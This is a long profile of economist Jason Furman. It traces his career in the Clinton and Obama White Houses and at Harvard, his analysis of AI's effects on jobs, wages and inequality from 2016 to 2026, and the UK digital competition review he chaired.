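# Jason Furman's career in economic policy and his work on AI

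## Career from graduate school to the White House and Harvard

Jason Furman, born in New York City in 1970, is an American economist who advised President Barack Obama for eight years. From August 2013 to January 2017 he chaired the Council of Economic Advisers (CEA), the small White House office that advises the president on the economy. He now teaches at Harvard. He specializes in budgets, taxes and labor markets rather than artificial intelligence (AI), and his opinions on AI are taken seriously in economic policy mostly because of the posts he has held. He chaired the CEA when the White House published its December 2016 report on AI and the economy, and he later led the panel behind the UK's 2019 review of digital competition. He is also a contributing opinion writer at the New York Times.

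### Harvard, the World Bank and the Clinton White House

Furman gives the fullest account of his early career in *Jason Furman Oral History, interview 1*, which the University of Virginia's Miller Center recorded in April 2021. The account relies on his memory, often of events decades earlier, and he warns more than once that his figures are approximate.

Furman earned a bachelor's degree in social studies at Harvard in 1992. His first economics teacher there was Martin Feldstein, who had chaired the CEA under President Reagan. The two continued to argue for decades. After earning a master's degree in economics at the London School of Economics, Furman returned to Harvard for a doctorate in government, discovered he preferred economics, and switched. He expected to become a professor.

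In 1996 Joseph Stiglitz, then chair of the CEA and later a Nobel laureate, was looking for a graduate student to join the staff for a year. Furman got the job after a half-hour phone interview in which Stiglitz did nearly all the talking. The planned year became four. Janet Yellen, who succeeded Stiglitz, offered to make him her senior adviser. He accepted, then sheepishly withdrew to follow Stiglitz to the World Bank.

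During the East Asian financial crisis, Furman worked with Stiglitz, a fierce critic of the International Monetary Fund, on the case that early budget cuts and high interest rates were deepening the slump. In about 1998, the two also wrote a paper questioning the then-standard view that inequality helps growth. Furman spent the last two Clinton years at the National Economic Council (NEC), the White House office that coordinates economic policy. There he wrote talking points more often than he ran regressions, mostly about what to do with the budget surplus. In 2000, he joined Al Gore's presidential campaign for its final two months.

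Furman found it hard to return to his dissertation because his mathematics was rusty and he kept writing articles against President George W. Bush's tax cuts. Greg Mankiw, his main adviser and a Republican who supported those cuts, told him to stop answering calls from Washington until he had finished. Furman did so for about two years. His thesis, three papers on monetary economics and international finance, had almost nothing to do with the tax and Social Security questions he cared about, and he later wondered whether that was deliberate. "I don't think research should be advocacy," he told the Miller Center, and he had no political stake in questions about exchange rates. He received his PhD in 2004.

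By then he had left the academic track. In 2003 he agreed to spend one week working on the presidential campaign of Wesley Clark, a retired general, and ended up as its policy director. When Clark dropped out in early 2004, Furman became director of economic policy for John Kerry, the eventual Democratic nominee.

### Social Security and the Hamilton Project

After Kerry lost, Furman moved to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a liberal-leaning research group, and spent 2005 fighting President Bush's plan to add individual investment accounts to Social Security, the public pension system. The administration never published an analysis of its own plan, so reporters who wanted numbers came to Furman. He acknowledges that this was as much advocacy as research, because he knew the conclusion before he began. The advocacy seems to have worked. *Furman Furor*, a 2008 article in The American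 Prospect, criticizes him on other matters but calls him "a staunch ally" in that fight and ranks him near the top of the economists who took part.

Furman agreed that Social Security needed changes, and his counterproposal was "dependency indexing." The program's finances depend on the ratio of retirees to people of working age, which rises when birth rates fall as well as when people live longer. Linking only the retirement age to life expectancy would therefore miss much of the problem. Furman wanted to tie both taxes and benefits (or the retirement age) to the ratio, so that each would adjust as it rose. Nobody has adopted the idea. The debates left him with lasting friendships among Republican economists and a habit of looking for the part of an opponent's plan he could accept.

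Furman says he took over the Hamilton Project, a policy group at the Brookings Institution in Washington, in 2007. Robert Rubin, Clinton's former Treasury secretary, and the financier Roger Altman had founded it to develop detailed proposals from what Furman calls the centrist, "wonky" wing of the Democratic Party. In January 2008, before the investment bank Bear Stearns failed, Furman and his colleague Doug Elmendorf published a paper calling for quick fiscal stimulus.

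### The Walmart dispute

Obama hired Furman as his campaign's economic policy director in June 2008, and the unions objected at once, partly over trade and his connection to Rubin. They were angriest about a 2005 paper in which Furman had called Walmart "A Progressive Success Story."

Furman argued that Walmart raises the real incomes of low-income families by lowering the prices of goods on which they spend much of their money. In a 2005 column that CalWatchdog (2013) quotes, the Washington Post columnist Sebastian Mallaby reported Furman's estimate that discounts on food alone were worth at least $50 billion a year to American shoppers. Mallaby added that Furman had never taken money from Walmart. In a passage that Econlib (2013) reproduces, Furman wrote that he might well oppose a store in his own neighborhood, Manhattan's West Village, but "wouldn't kid" himself that this had anything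 to do with helping the poor. He also held that the campaign to make Walmart raise wages was doing "collateral damage" to working people, a phrase that The Nation's *Obama’s Chicago Boys* criticized him for using.

Unions thought the company paid its workers badly, and they were in the middle of a national campaign to change that when Furman, a prominent Democrat, defended it. Marco Trbovich of the United Steelworkers, who had worked with Furman on the Kerry campaign, told the Los Angeles Times' *New Obama aide has his share of critics* (2008) that Furman was bright but "an unalloyed cheerleader" for trade policies that he said had destroyed manufacturing jobs. Lori Wallach of the advocacy group Public Citizen cited his "anti-worker writings." An email circulating among activists also quoted a 2006 television interview in which Furman had seemed open to private Social Security accounts, although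 he had spent the previous year fighting them. The campaign replied that some of the quotations were inaccurate or out of context. Dorf on Law's *The Usual Suspects* (2008) quotes Furman's reply from the New York Times, in which he said his job was to gather advice for Obama: "My own views, such as they are, are irrelevant."

The two sides were largely measuring different things. A $50 billion gain to shoppers does not show what Walmart paid its employees or whether rival stores cut wages to keep up, and low wages at Walmart do not show that its poorer customers would be better off without it. The real disagreement was over the remedy. Furman wanted to leave the low prices alone and supplement the incomes of low-paid workers through taxes and public benefits, while the unions wanted the employer to pay. Furman told the Miller Center that his position in 2008 had been to let the market work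 and then redistribute, with less attention to minimum wages, unions or monopoly, and that he had since "changed on this some."

The dispute over Furman's Walmart paper resumed when Obama nominated him to chair the CEA. Parramore (2013), in *Obama Nominates America’s Biggest Walmart Cheerleader as His Chief Economic Adviser*, revisited the paper, and an editor's note above the article described a rebuttal by the economists Jared Bernstein and Josh Bivens as thorough. Yet Bernstein, who worked at the union-friendly Economic Policy Institute, had defended Furman's 2008 appointment. He told the Los Angeles Times that Furman's ultimate goals were much the same as Obama's, and that Obama would set policy.

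### Two offices, and the Obama years

Furman believes he is the only person to have worked twice at both the Council of Economic Advisers (CEA) and the National Economic Council (NEC). The CEA has three members and a staff of about 35, many of them academic economists on leave for a year or two. They study data, judge research and tell the president what the economics implies. The NEC, which dates from the Clinton administration, is more managerial. Its staff collect the departments' views, present the options to the president as an "honest broker," and then work with Congress and the press office to get the decision carried out. Furman recalls that economists at the CEA measured growth over a business cycle, while those at the NEC measured it over a presidential term to compare Clinton with Bush and Reagan.

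Furman began the Obama years as deputy director of the National Economic Council under Lawrence Summers. His largest task was the Recovery Act, the stimulus law of February 2009, and the first problem was deciding how large it should be. Economists estimate the stimulus needed by dividing the output gap by the multiplier. The output gap is the difference between what the economy could produce and what it is producing, and the multiplier is the number of dollars of output that each dollar of stimulus creates. Christina Romer, the incoming chair of the Council of Economic Advisers, raised her estimate from $1.3 trillion to $1.6 trillion after working on it with Furman, while Democrats in Congress were talking about $300 billion.

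Furman surveyed outside economists for an internal memo, which he admits was partly meant to build support for a bigger stimulus. When Stiglitz suggested $500 billion, Furman asked whether he could list his figure as $1 trillion, and Stiglitz agreed. The bill reached about $900 billion in the House before four senators cut it back. The result was larger than any earlier American stimulus but still too small. By 2021 Furman thought it should have been closer to $3 trillion, because the team had overestimated both the multiplier and the economy's ability to recover on its own. He doubts that a better estimate would have changed the outcome, since Congress limited the size of the bill. He may be right, but the conclusion is also convenient for him because he helped choose the strategy.

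Furman was the main White House staff member for the tax provisions of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 law that extended health insurance. The provision he cared about most became known as the "Cadillac tax." American workers pay tax on their wages but not on the health insurance their employers provide, and many economists think this encourages overpriced plans. Furman had proposed limiting the tax break before he joined Obama's campaign, which then ran advertisements attacking Obama's opponent, John McCain, for a similar idea. The compromise was to tax employers, and only on the most expensive plans. Union leaders, whose members had won generous coverage, threatened to oppose the whole law. Furman joined Vice President Joe Biden in late-night negotiations, and the White House gave up about half of the tax to save the rest. Congress later delayed the tax twice and repealed it under President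 Trump, so it never took effect.

Furman also helped draft the administration's plan to overhaul corporate taxes. The plan did not become law, but a narrower bargain did in 2015. Senate Democrats wanted to make a business tax credit for research permanent. Furman, by then at the CEA, persuaded Obama to threaten a veto unless Congress did the same for credits that went mainly to low-income families with children, and Congress made both permanent.

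Furman's appointment as chair in 2013 was slightly unusual because recent chairs had been distinguished academics. He worried enough about his thin research record to ask Mankiw and Feldstein whether he should take the job. They and others told him that having a president who listened to him mattered more than having more publications. A group of Republican economists endorsed him, and the Senate confirmed him by voice vote.

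As chair he wrote fewer policy proposals and more analysis. He chose questions he could not already answer, such as why the share of American men working or looking for work had been falling since the 1950s. With Peter Orszag, a former Obama budget director, he wrote a paper connecting inequality to weak competition between firms, and in 2016 the administration ordered its agencies to do more to promote competition. When his staff developed a better measure of economic growth, he waited three months to release it, until it made Obama's record look slightly worse, so that nobody could take it for spin.

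Obama did not always follow the CEA's advice. Cecilia Muñoz, who ran the White House's Domestic Policy Council, wanted to extend overtime pay to more workers, but Furman thought employers would respond by cutting hours and base pay. They put both arguments in one memo, and Obama sided with Muñoz, in part because he was already fighting labor over a trade agreement. At about the same time, he sided with Furman against publishing a government rating of colleges, after CEA staff found that a college's rank could vary widely depending on the method. Furman thought the process had worked in both cases, and he told the Miller Center that a president who took all of his advice would have been "a total disaster."

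### Harvard and outside work

Furman left government in January 2017. His title at Harvard is Aetna Professor of the Practice of Economic Policy, and he divides the post between the economics department and the Kennedy School, the university's school of public policy. He is also a nonresident senior fellow at the Peterson Institute for International Economics, a Washington think tank. Since 2019 he has taught Ec10, Harvard's largest course, with the economist David Laibson. It is the introductory course Furman once took from Feldstein. In May 2026 he succeeded Summers, his former boss, as Weil director of the Kennedy School's Mossavar-Rahmani Center for Business and Government. In Harvard Magazine's *Jason Furman to Lead Center for Business and Government*, he names the governance of AI among the issues he wants the center to take up.

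Furman's formal ties to the AI industry began in January 2017, soon after he returned to private life, when he joined the board of the Partnership on AI. The nonprofit brings together technology companies, researchers and civil society groups. The Partnership on AI's *Jason Furman* lists him as an independent director, alongside board members from Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft.

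In July 2025, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced a 12-month collaboration in which Furman, Michael Strain of the American Enterprise Institute and OpenAI's chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, would study AI's effects on productivity and jobs (OpenAI, 2025). The announcement does not mention pay. Harvard Kennedy School's list of Furman's outside activities includes the entry "OpenAI: Consulting," which does not appear in an earlier version of the list. The list covers "the most recent reporting period" without giving dates, and it does not disclose the subject of the work or any fee. It also notes that some activities on such lists are unpaid. The entry may refer to the 2025 collaboration or to other work.

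## Automation, jobs and inequality: his argument from 2016 to 2026

### The 2016 White House report

In December 2016, a month before he left office, Furman and four other White House officials signed the cover letter to the Executive Office of the President's *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016). They judged it unlikely that machines would show "broadly-applicable intelligence" equal to or above that of humans within 20 years, but expected them to overtake people at more and more individual tasks. Much of the report depends on that judgment, because it allowed economists to treat AI as the next wave of automation and use earlier waves to predict its effects.

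Estimates of the share of jobs at risk from automation over the following decade or two ran from 9 to 47 percent. The high figure came from Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University, who had AI experts classify occupations by whether foreseeable technology could replace them. Researchers at the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, got the low figure by looking at tasks rather than whole occupations. Most jobs involve several tasks, and a machine that does some of them changes the job without ending it. Neither number is a forecast of job losses, since employers may not adopt a technology just because it works. For comparison, the White House team noted that shrinking and closing businesses eliminate about 6 percent of American jobs every three months, and that other businesses add slightly more.

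The team proposed three strategies:

- invest in AI, including through government research funding;
- educate and train Americans for the jobs of the future;
- help workers through the transition and strengthen their bargaining power, so that they share in the growth.

The third included better unemployment insurance and a new wage insurance program, which would top up the pay of people who lose a job and have to take one that pays less. The team acknowledged that most of these steps would be important even without AI. The United States was then spending 0.1 percent of its output on programs such as retraining and job-search help, compared with an average of 0.6 percent in other OECD countries. A box headed "The End of Work?" considered whether AI might sharply reduce the overall need for human workers, but the team labeled that scenario speculative.

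### Why the past was not reassuring

Furman developed his own version of the argument in a book chapter, *Should We Be Reassured If Automation in the Future Looks Like Automation...* (2019), which he first presented at a 2017 conference. He argued that it would be bad enough if future automation resembled recent automation, which had come with rising inequality and a growing number of men out of work. Optimists about AI often point out that people have feared machines for centuries and that there are still plenty of jobs. Furman accepted this history but did not find it reassuring.

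He began, though, by arguing that the economy had too little automation and needed more AI. Growth in labor productivity, or output per hour worked, had slowed in 35 of 36 advanced economies, and the average fell from 2.7 percent a year between 1996 and 2006 to 1.0 percent between 2006 and 2016. Output per hour doubles in about 26 years at the faster rate and about 70 at the slower one. Some people attribute the slowdown to statistics that miss much of the value of free digital services. Furman replied that the statistics had also missed a great deal in the earlier decade, when the web and email spread, and that growth had slowed even in industries whose output is easy to measure.

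Over long periods, about 95 percent of Americans who want a job have been able to find one, which Furman attributes to supply and demand. When machines take over work that less-skilled people did, employers want fewer of those people at the old wage, so their wages fall relative to other workers' until employers will hire them again. Full-time workers with only a high school degree kept their jobs partly by accepting lower relative pay, which fell from over 70 percent of what college graduates earned in 1975 to just over 50 percent in 2016.

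Furman looked at men aged 25 to 54, whose labor force participation rate (the share working or looking for work) fell from 98 percent in the 1950s to 89 percent in 2016. He chose men because women's participation rose for social reasons during most of the period, which would have hidden any effect of technology. The unemployment rate can stay low while participation falls because it does not count people who have stopped looking for work. The decline was concentrated among men with a high school degree or less. Their relative wages were also falling, which suggests that demand for their work had dropped.

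Economists usually say that displaced workers find new jobs in the long run. Furman agreed, but pointed out that the "short run" in economics means only that the economy has not yet settled, which can take decades. The economy might even move from one short run into another without ever settling. The existing trend was enough to worry him, even without a forecast of mass unemployment. Men's labor force participation was falling by nearly 0.2 percentage points a year, and another 25 years of that would lower it to about 84 percent.

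Furman also argued that technology alone does not determine what happens to jobs and inequality. Other rich countries adopted similar technology, yet inequality rose more in the United States, and men's labor force participation fell more steeply there than almost anywhere else. He concluded that American policy was partly to blame and that better policy could help. The comparison is good evidence for that conclusion, but it weakens the historical parallel, because such different results among countries with similar technology make the American decline a poor measure of automation's own effect. Furman claimed only that technology "may partly account" for the decline.

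### Which workers were at risk

Frey and Osborne disagreed with the OECD researchers about how many jobs were at risk, but both found that the risk fell mainly on people with low pay or little schooling. The OECD researchers estimated that 44 percent of American workers without a high school degree held jobs made up of highly automatable tasks, compared with 1 percent of those with a bachelor's degree or more. For the 2016 report, the CEA ranked Frey and Osborne's occupations by hourly wage and put the risk at 83 percent for jobs paying under $20, 31 percent for those paying $20 to $40, and 4 percent for those paying more.

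Furman used the 83 and 4 percent figures again in two later papers but described them differently in each. In the 2019 chapter, they are shares of occupations at risk. *AI and the Economy* (2018), which he wrote with Robert Seamans of New York University, gives a job paying under $20 an hour an 83 percent probability of automation. The inconsistency goes back to the 2016 report, where the text and chart title describe a share of jobs but the chart's axis label reads "median probability."

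The two descriptions are not equivalent. Either 83 of every 100 low-paid jobs were at high risk, or the middle job in the low-paid group had a risk score of 83 percent. The second is more likely. In 2010, the year of the wage data, more than half of American jobs paid under $20 an hour. If 83 percent of those had been at high risk, the share for all jobs would have been well above Frey and Osborne's 47 percent. Under either reading, risk fell steeply as pay rose. Furman's argument depends only on that pattern, because he expected automation to reduce demand for workers who were already badly paid.

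### The case against replacing the safety net with a basic income

Fear of mass unemployment had revived interest in a universal basic income (UBI), a regular, unconditional cash payment to everyone. Many proposals would pay for it partly by abolishing existing programs such as food assistance. Furman opposed such proposals. He did not expect most people to become unemployable, so he thought training and help with finding work addressed the problem more directly. He also thought replacing existing programs with a UBI would hurt the poor, because most of the money from those programs goes to the lower half of the income distribution, and most of the money from a UBI would not.

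Suppose, for example, that a country has 100 adults, 20 of them poor, and an antipoverty budget of $200,000. If the government spends it all on the poor, each of them gets $10,000. If it divides the money equally among all adults, everyone gets $2,000, including the 80 who are not poor, and each poor adult is $8,000 worse off. Paying everyone $10,000 would cost $1 million, five times the original budget.

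The example leaves out taxes. If the government raised the extra $800,000 mainly from its richest citizens, they would pay back more than their $10,000, and the poor would lose nothing. Furman makes an exception for a country willing to collect a much larger share of its income in tax, but he doubts that the United States is one. Furman and Seamans estimate that a typical American proposal would cost an additional $1 trillion or so a year, even after the savings from abolished programs. Covering that would require roughly doubling payroll taxes or raising individual income taxes by half. His argument therefore applies to a UBI that replaces other programs at close to current tax levels, and mostly doesn't apply to a generously funded one.

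Furman and Seamans were also unconvinced that a guaranteed income would encourage people to start businesses, since they found little sign of it in places with similar payments, such as Alaska and Norway. They compared UBI with two alternatives tied to work. The Earned Income Tax Credit supplements low earnings, and some proposals to expand it for workers without children would cost about $5 billion a year. Guaranteeing government jobs at $15 an hour would cost $300 billion or more if 10 million people took them, and might trap some of those people in work with no prospects. Furman and Seamans leaned toward wage subsidies but thought all three ideas deserved more research.

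### When AI would be different

Furman and Seamans also explained why automation need not reduce employment overall. In their account, innovation affects jobs through four channels:

- Machines displace workers in the industry that adopts them.
- New kinds of work appear. One study they cite found that fulfillment and call centers had added more jobs than department stores had lost.
- Higher productivity raises incomes, and people spend some of the money on things like restaurants and travel, where employers then need more staff.
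- Machines take over some of the tasks in a job, and the worker does the rest with a better tool.

Automation directly destroys jobs only by displacing workers, and its total effect on employment depends on whether its other effects outweigh that displacement. One team of researchers found that each industrial robot in Germany eliminated two manufacturing jobs, but that service industries added enough jobs to make up for them. Other researchers found that robots had significantly reduced employment in the American car industry, so new jobs don't always offset the losses, at least within a single industry.

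They thought AI could break the pattern in two situations. It might spread so fast that it hit the whole economy at once. Adjustment could then take decades, and unemployment would rise substantially in the meantime. Or AI might replace a much wider range of abilities that only humans had possessed. They wrote that AI would have to become closer to "general AI" for either to happen. In 2018 it mostly made prediction cheaper, much as computers had made arithmetic cheaper, and they expected a series of disruptions to particular industries and skills.

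### "We Must Act Now"

By July 2026 Furman had signed a statement that took a much more urgent position. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) announced the statement, which the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham had organized. More than 200 people signed at first, including 16 Nobel laureates. Axios' *Top economists' AI warning* (2026) lists Furman among the signers and prints the full text. The signers write that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years" and warn of a transformation larger than the Industrial Revolution in far less time, which could bring both large-scale job displacement and major gains in living standards. They call on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study what is coming and to build institutions that steer AI toward complementing people.

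The 20-year horizon in the 2016 cover letter and the 10-year horizon in the 2026 statement both end in 2036. The two documents do not strictly contradict each other, because "may" expresses only a possibility and "radically more powerful" need not mean human-level. But the signers were describing change too fast for the labor market to absorb, which Furman and Seamans had in 2018 considered a departure from AI's path. The statement also calls for steering the technology itself. Furman had ended his 2019 chapter by finding "little basis" for AI to change the overall direction of policy much, and his remedies then were mostly education, taxes and support for workers.

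It does not say how. Axios attributed the breadth of the support to the vagueness of the text, and Furman's signature does not show that he backed a detailed program. John Cochrane of Stanford's Hoover Institution objected that the signers wanted policymakers to act "before they have any idea what they're doing," and was glad that nobody had steered the development of the steam engine. Daron Acemoglu of MIT, who signed, answered that the AI industry's current goal amounts to displacing people from meaningful work, so redirecting it has to come first. Furman's published reasoning before 2026 was in some ways closer to Cochrane's, at least on whether AI called for a new approach.

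The productivity slowdown that made Furman want more automation also seems to have ended, at least for now. According to Particle.news' *AI Is Remaking Work, Not Erasing It*, he reports that American output per hour outside farming has grown about 2.8 percent a year since 2023. In the 2016 report, American productivity growth was 2.5 percent a year in the decade after 1995 and 1.0 percent in the decade after that. The measures may not match exactly, and the recent figure doesn't show how much of the improvement came from AI.

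### Young workers since ChatGPT

In June 2026 Furman contributed to *Economists Weigh In on the Future of Work and AI* (2026), a Wall Street Journal feature on whether AI would improve workers' lives or eliminate their jobs. In November he was more specific, writing in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last* (2026) that the country faced "very difficult and challenging issues, at least in certain pockets of the labor market." As evidence, he linked to Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers...*, a summary of their research at Stanford.

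The full study, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2026), uses records from the payroll company ADP to follow the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million employees in any month. The researchers sorted occupations into five groups by how exposed their tasks are to language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and grew about 10 percent in the other three. Employment in the two most exposed groups was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the others, up from a gap of 15 percent in July 2025. Older workers showed no comparable gap.

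The gap came mainly from employers hiring fewer young people, and it appeared where people use AI more to automate tasks than to assist with them. Employment differed, but base pay hardly did. This doesn't fit well with Furman's older account, in which relative wages fall and most of the jobs survive. It fits better with his warning about a long and painful short run.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they account for the education that occupations require, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and the gap is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. A hiring freeze across all ages would also quickly shrink an occupation's youngest group, because about a quarter of workers aged 22 to 25 turn 26 each year. But the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when the researchers exclude technology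 firms. AI is a plausible partial cause, though the study cannot establish how much it contributed.

The evidence against a broad effect is stronger. In the ADP sample itself, total employment rose about 6 percent after November 2022, and even in the most exposed fifth of occupations it rose about 4 percent. EIG (2025), a Washington think tank, found that between 2022 and early 2025 unemployment rose by 0.30 percentage points among the most exposed workers, compared with 0.94 points among the least exposed. Researchers at Yale's Budget Lab concluded that their data showed mostly "stability, not major disruption," as Fortune (2026) reported in February.

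The evidence on recent graduates is mixed. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no jump in their unemployment in the summer of 2026 and no significant rise compared with older graduates or young people without a degree. Yet Sperling and Waldman (2026), in *The Solution to the AI Catch-22*, cite Census Bureau research showing that graduates of the most AI-exposed majors became less likely to find a first job after ChatGPT's release. These findings can all be true. A graduate who wanted to write software but works in a shop counts as employed in Fairlie and Wu's figures and is missing from the exposed occupations in the Stanford data. The evidence supports Furman's phrase about "certain pockets" but not much more.

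### Whether low-paid work is still the most exposed

The wage gradient from 2016 has not held up well. Digital Applied (2026), a business blog, describes a March 2026 study in which Anthropic's economists Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory measured workers' exposure to AI by the tasks people actually use the company's model, Claude, for. The most exposed workers earned about 47 percent more than those with no exposure. Roughly 30 percent of workers, including cooks, mechanics and bartenders, had almost no exposure.

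Because Claude cannot drive a truck, Massenkoff and McCrory's usage measure doesn't capture the risk to the 2.2 to 3.1 million driving jobs that the CEA thought self-driving vehicles would threaten or substantially change. Heavy use of AI in an occupation also doesn't necessarily mean job losses. But for language models, the direction has clearly reversed, which matters for Furman's argument about inequality. If AI reduces demand for well-paid office workers, their relative wages would fall, narrowing the gap between college graduates and everyone else. The 2016 report describes a precedent from the 19th century, when factory machines undercut skilled artisans and inequality declined. It also describes how inequality could still rise if most of the gains go to the owners of capital and a few dominant firms.

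The main claim of Furman's November 2026 essay is that AI could now do most of the work of the CEA's staff. He used to sort jobs by pay or skill, but in the essay he argued that a worker's risk depends on the mix of tasks in the job. Junior staff at the CEA and the National Economic Council have similar backgrounds and abilities, but he thinks those at the NEC are safer because they spend much of their time running meetings and building coalitions, while those at the CEA mostly analyze data and write at a computer. He doubts that the standard measures of AI exposure can capture such differences.

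## Competition in digital markets and among AI companies

Whether most of the gains from AI go to a few dominant firms depends partly on how easily other companies can challenge them. Furman has been more hopeful about competition among chatbots than he was about competition among search engines and social networks.

### Why dominant digital firms are hard to challenge

In their 2018 paper, Furman and Seamans described how network effects, switching costs and large datasets can protect a dominant company. A service has network effects when it becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. People join Facebook because their friends are there, and they have little reason to move to a better network without them. Network effects can also link two groups of customers. Advertisers want to reach a large audience, so a platform can give its service away to users and charge advertisers.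 This makes weak competition harder to detect, because economists usually look for high prices. A company that charges users nothing might instead harm them by no longer improving its product.

A switching cost is what a customer loses in money, time or data by moving to a rival. Although an online competitor is only a click away, Furman and Seamans thought switching costs were closer to zero in the web's early days, when search engines were directories of websites and worked as well with few users as with many. Modern search engines use data on their users' behavior to improve their results. A new one therefore needs a lot of users before its results are any good, and it has no data on a person who has just switched to it.

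Data could matter even more to AI start-ups, which need large datasets to train their systems. But the evidence that more data gives a company an advantage was weaker than the theory. One study of Amazon's forecasts found that data on more products did not make them more accurate, and that lengthening each product's history brought diminishing gains. Another found little sign that search engines gave better results when they used data from a longer period. A new company may therefore not need as much data as the market leader, though it still needs enough to start.

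One popular remedy is data portability, which lets customers take their data from one provider to another. A 1996 American law did something similar for telephone numbers. Furman and Seamans expected portability to increase competition between established firms, but they doubted it would be enough for a start-up that needs data to train a model, because the start-up would have to persuade many people individually to transfer their data. They suggested that a trusted third party, such as a group of universities or a government agency, could hold large datasets and give start-ups access under conditions that protect privacy.

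One possible job for a new federal AI agency was to hold that data, but Furman and Seamans did not recommend creating such an agency. If it were to enforce rules, they asked why existing enforcers couldn't do the same work. If it were only to give advice, each department might hire its own experts instead. They also asked whether AI is a separate field or a tool used in many fields. If it is a tool, the government could put AI specialists in the highway safety agency to examine self-driving cars and in the securities regulator to examine automated trading. They left the choice open, although their questions mostly favor using existing regulators.

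### The Furman Review

Furman chaired a panel on digital competition that the UK government set up in September 2018. Philip Hammond, the finance minister, and Greg Clark, the business secretary, had jointly commissioned it. Deutscher (2019) attributes the decision to concern about industrial concentration, the amount of data held by a few companies, and the rise of a small number of "super-platforms." The other members were the economists Diane Coyle and Amelia Fletcher, the competition lawyer Philip Marsden and the computer scientist Derek McAuley.

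The Digital Competition Expert Panel took written evidence from more than 60 experts and organizations, held 11 round tables, and published its report, *Unlocking digital competition*, in March 2019. Most people call it the Furman Review.

Its central finding was that many digital markets "tip," meaning that once a company reaches a certain size, it tends to take most of the market. A search engine costs a great deal to build but almost nothing to offer to one more person, so the largest company has the lowest cost per user. More users also provide more data, which improves the service and attracts more users, and they bring in advertising money to spend on further improvements. Habit also helps the largest company. Google reportedly paid Apple $1 billion to be the iPhone's default search engine, even though users could easily change the setting.

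In the UK, Google accounted for over 92 percent of page views that came from search engines in December 2018. Google and Facebook together took an estimated 54 percent of UK spending on digital advertising in 2017, and Apple and Google shared almost the entire UK market for mobile operating systems.

But not every digital market tips. The panel found strong competition among five price comparison sites for financial services, and several dating services coexisted because people were willing to use more than one, which economists call "multi-homing."

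The panel thought the leading companies had become less likely to lose their place. Some of their defenders argued that this can always happen, as it did when Facebook overtook MySpace and Google overtook AltaVista. But AltaVista had led for about two years, while Google had already led for more than a decade and had far more data about its users. Market forces alone had not displaced IBM and Microsoft, since governments had brought antitrust cases against both before newer companies overtook them. The panel expected the next wave of technology to favor the existing giants too, because AI depended on large datasets and they had the best access to them.

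Still, the panel did not want to regulate digital platforms like electricity distributors, which would mean accepting that they were natural monopolies. It thought competition was possible if the government removed some obstacles. In the Bennett School's *Making Digital Competition Possible* (2019), a member of the panel argued that more competition would restrain other bad behavior, such as disregard for users' privacy.

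### The digital markets unit

The panel's main proposal was a digital markets unit that would set rules in advance. Under ordinary competition law, a regulator has to wait for a company to do something wrong and may then spend years proving it. The unit's code of conduct would apply only to companies with "strategic market status," meaning lasting power over a bottleneck that other businesses have to pass through to reach their customers.

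The panel illustrated the code with the example of a dominant search engine that displays its own price comparison service prominently and pushes rival services down the page. The European Commission had fined Google €2.4 billion for similar conduct in 2017, and Google's appeal was still under way when the panel reported. Under the code, a search company would know beforehand that it had to rank rivals fairly. If it failed to do so, the unit would aim to settle the matter in weeks or months, before those rivals went out of business.

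The unit could also require data mobility, in which one company sends a customer's data directly to another when the customer asks, and can keep sending updates. This goes further than portability, which often leaves people to download their data, convert it and upload it somewhere else. The UK government (2019) said people might transfer a list of friends to a new social media site or a search history to a new search engine. The panel's model was Open Banking, under which the UK's competition regulator made the largest banks share account information with other firms at a customer's request. About 200 organizations were then seeking approval to offer services using that information.

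Open standards would let entire services work together. Email already works this way, so someone with a Gmail address can write to someone who uses another provider. If messaging apps followed a common standard, people could join a small one without losing touch with friends on a big one, and the network effect would protect the big one much less. The panel acknowledged that this gets complicated for social networks. For instance, if a friend reads your posts through an app with poor privacy protection, it is unclear who is responsible when the app misuses them.

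Neither tool fully solves the problem for a start-up that needs data about thousands or millions of people at once, which Furman and Seamans had identified. For this, the panel proposed data openness, under which the unit could make a dominant company give rivals access to non-personal or anonymized data, perhaps inside a secure system that the data never leaves. To illustrate the benefits, the panel cited London's transport authority, which publishes live travel data. Citymapper used the data to build an app that competes with the authority's own journey planner, and Deloitte estimated that the open data produced benefits and savings of up to £130 million a year.

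But the transport authority is a public body that chose to release its data. Forcing a private company to share its data could make it less willing to invest in collecting it. The panel therefore considered forced sharing its most intrusive tool, to be used only when milder measures would not work.

The panel was more cautious about AI and algorithms, and proposed monitoring them without new rules. It worried that competing firms' pricing systems might together keep prices high. Furman and Seamans had raised a similar concern in 2018, writing that investigators traditionally find price-fixing in messages between companies, and that algorithms may leave none. The panel also worried that companies could use personal data to charge each customer the most they were willing to pay. It found no evidence that harmful personalized pricing was widespread, and noted that charging different prices can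 sometimes help a company serve more people.

### Mergers and the balance of harms

Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google and Microsoft had bought more than 400 companies in the previous ten years, and no regulator anywhere had blocked any of the deals. The panel concluded that authorities had been too lenient. They had probably let some bad mergers through, and they could not have stopped any good ones by mistake because they had stopped none.

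That seems right, but it doesn't establish how many of the deals were harmful. The panel did not reassess individual deals and thought most were harmless or beneficial. Because it had little data on digital mergers, it used a study of the drug industry as a rough guide. The researchers had estimated that at least 6 percent of acquisitions there each year were "killer acquisitions," in which a company buys a possible future rival to get rid of its product.

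The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can block a merger after an in-depth investigation if the merger is more likely than not to reduce competition substantially. The panel objected that this test depends only on how likely the harm is. Under the panel's proposed "balance of harms" test, the CMA would also consider how large the harm could be and weigh it against the merger's benefits.

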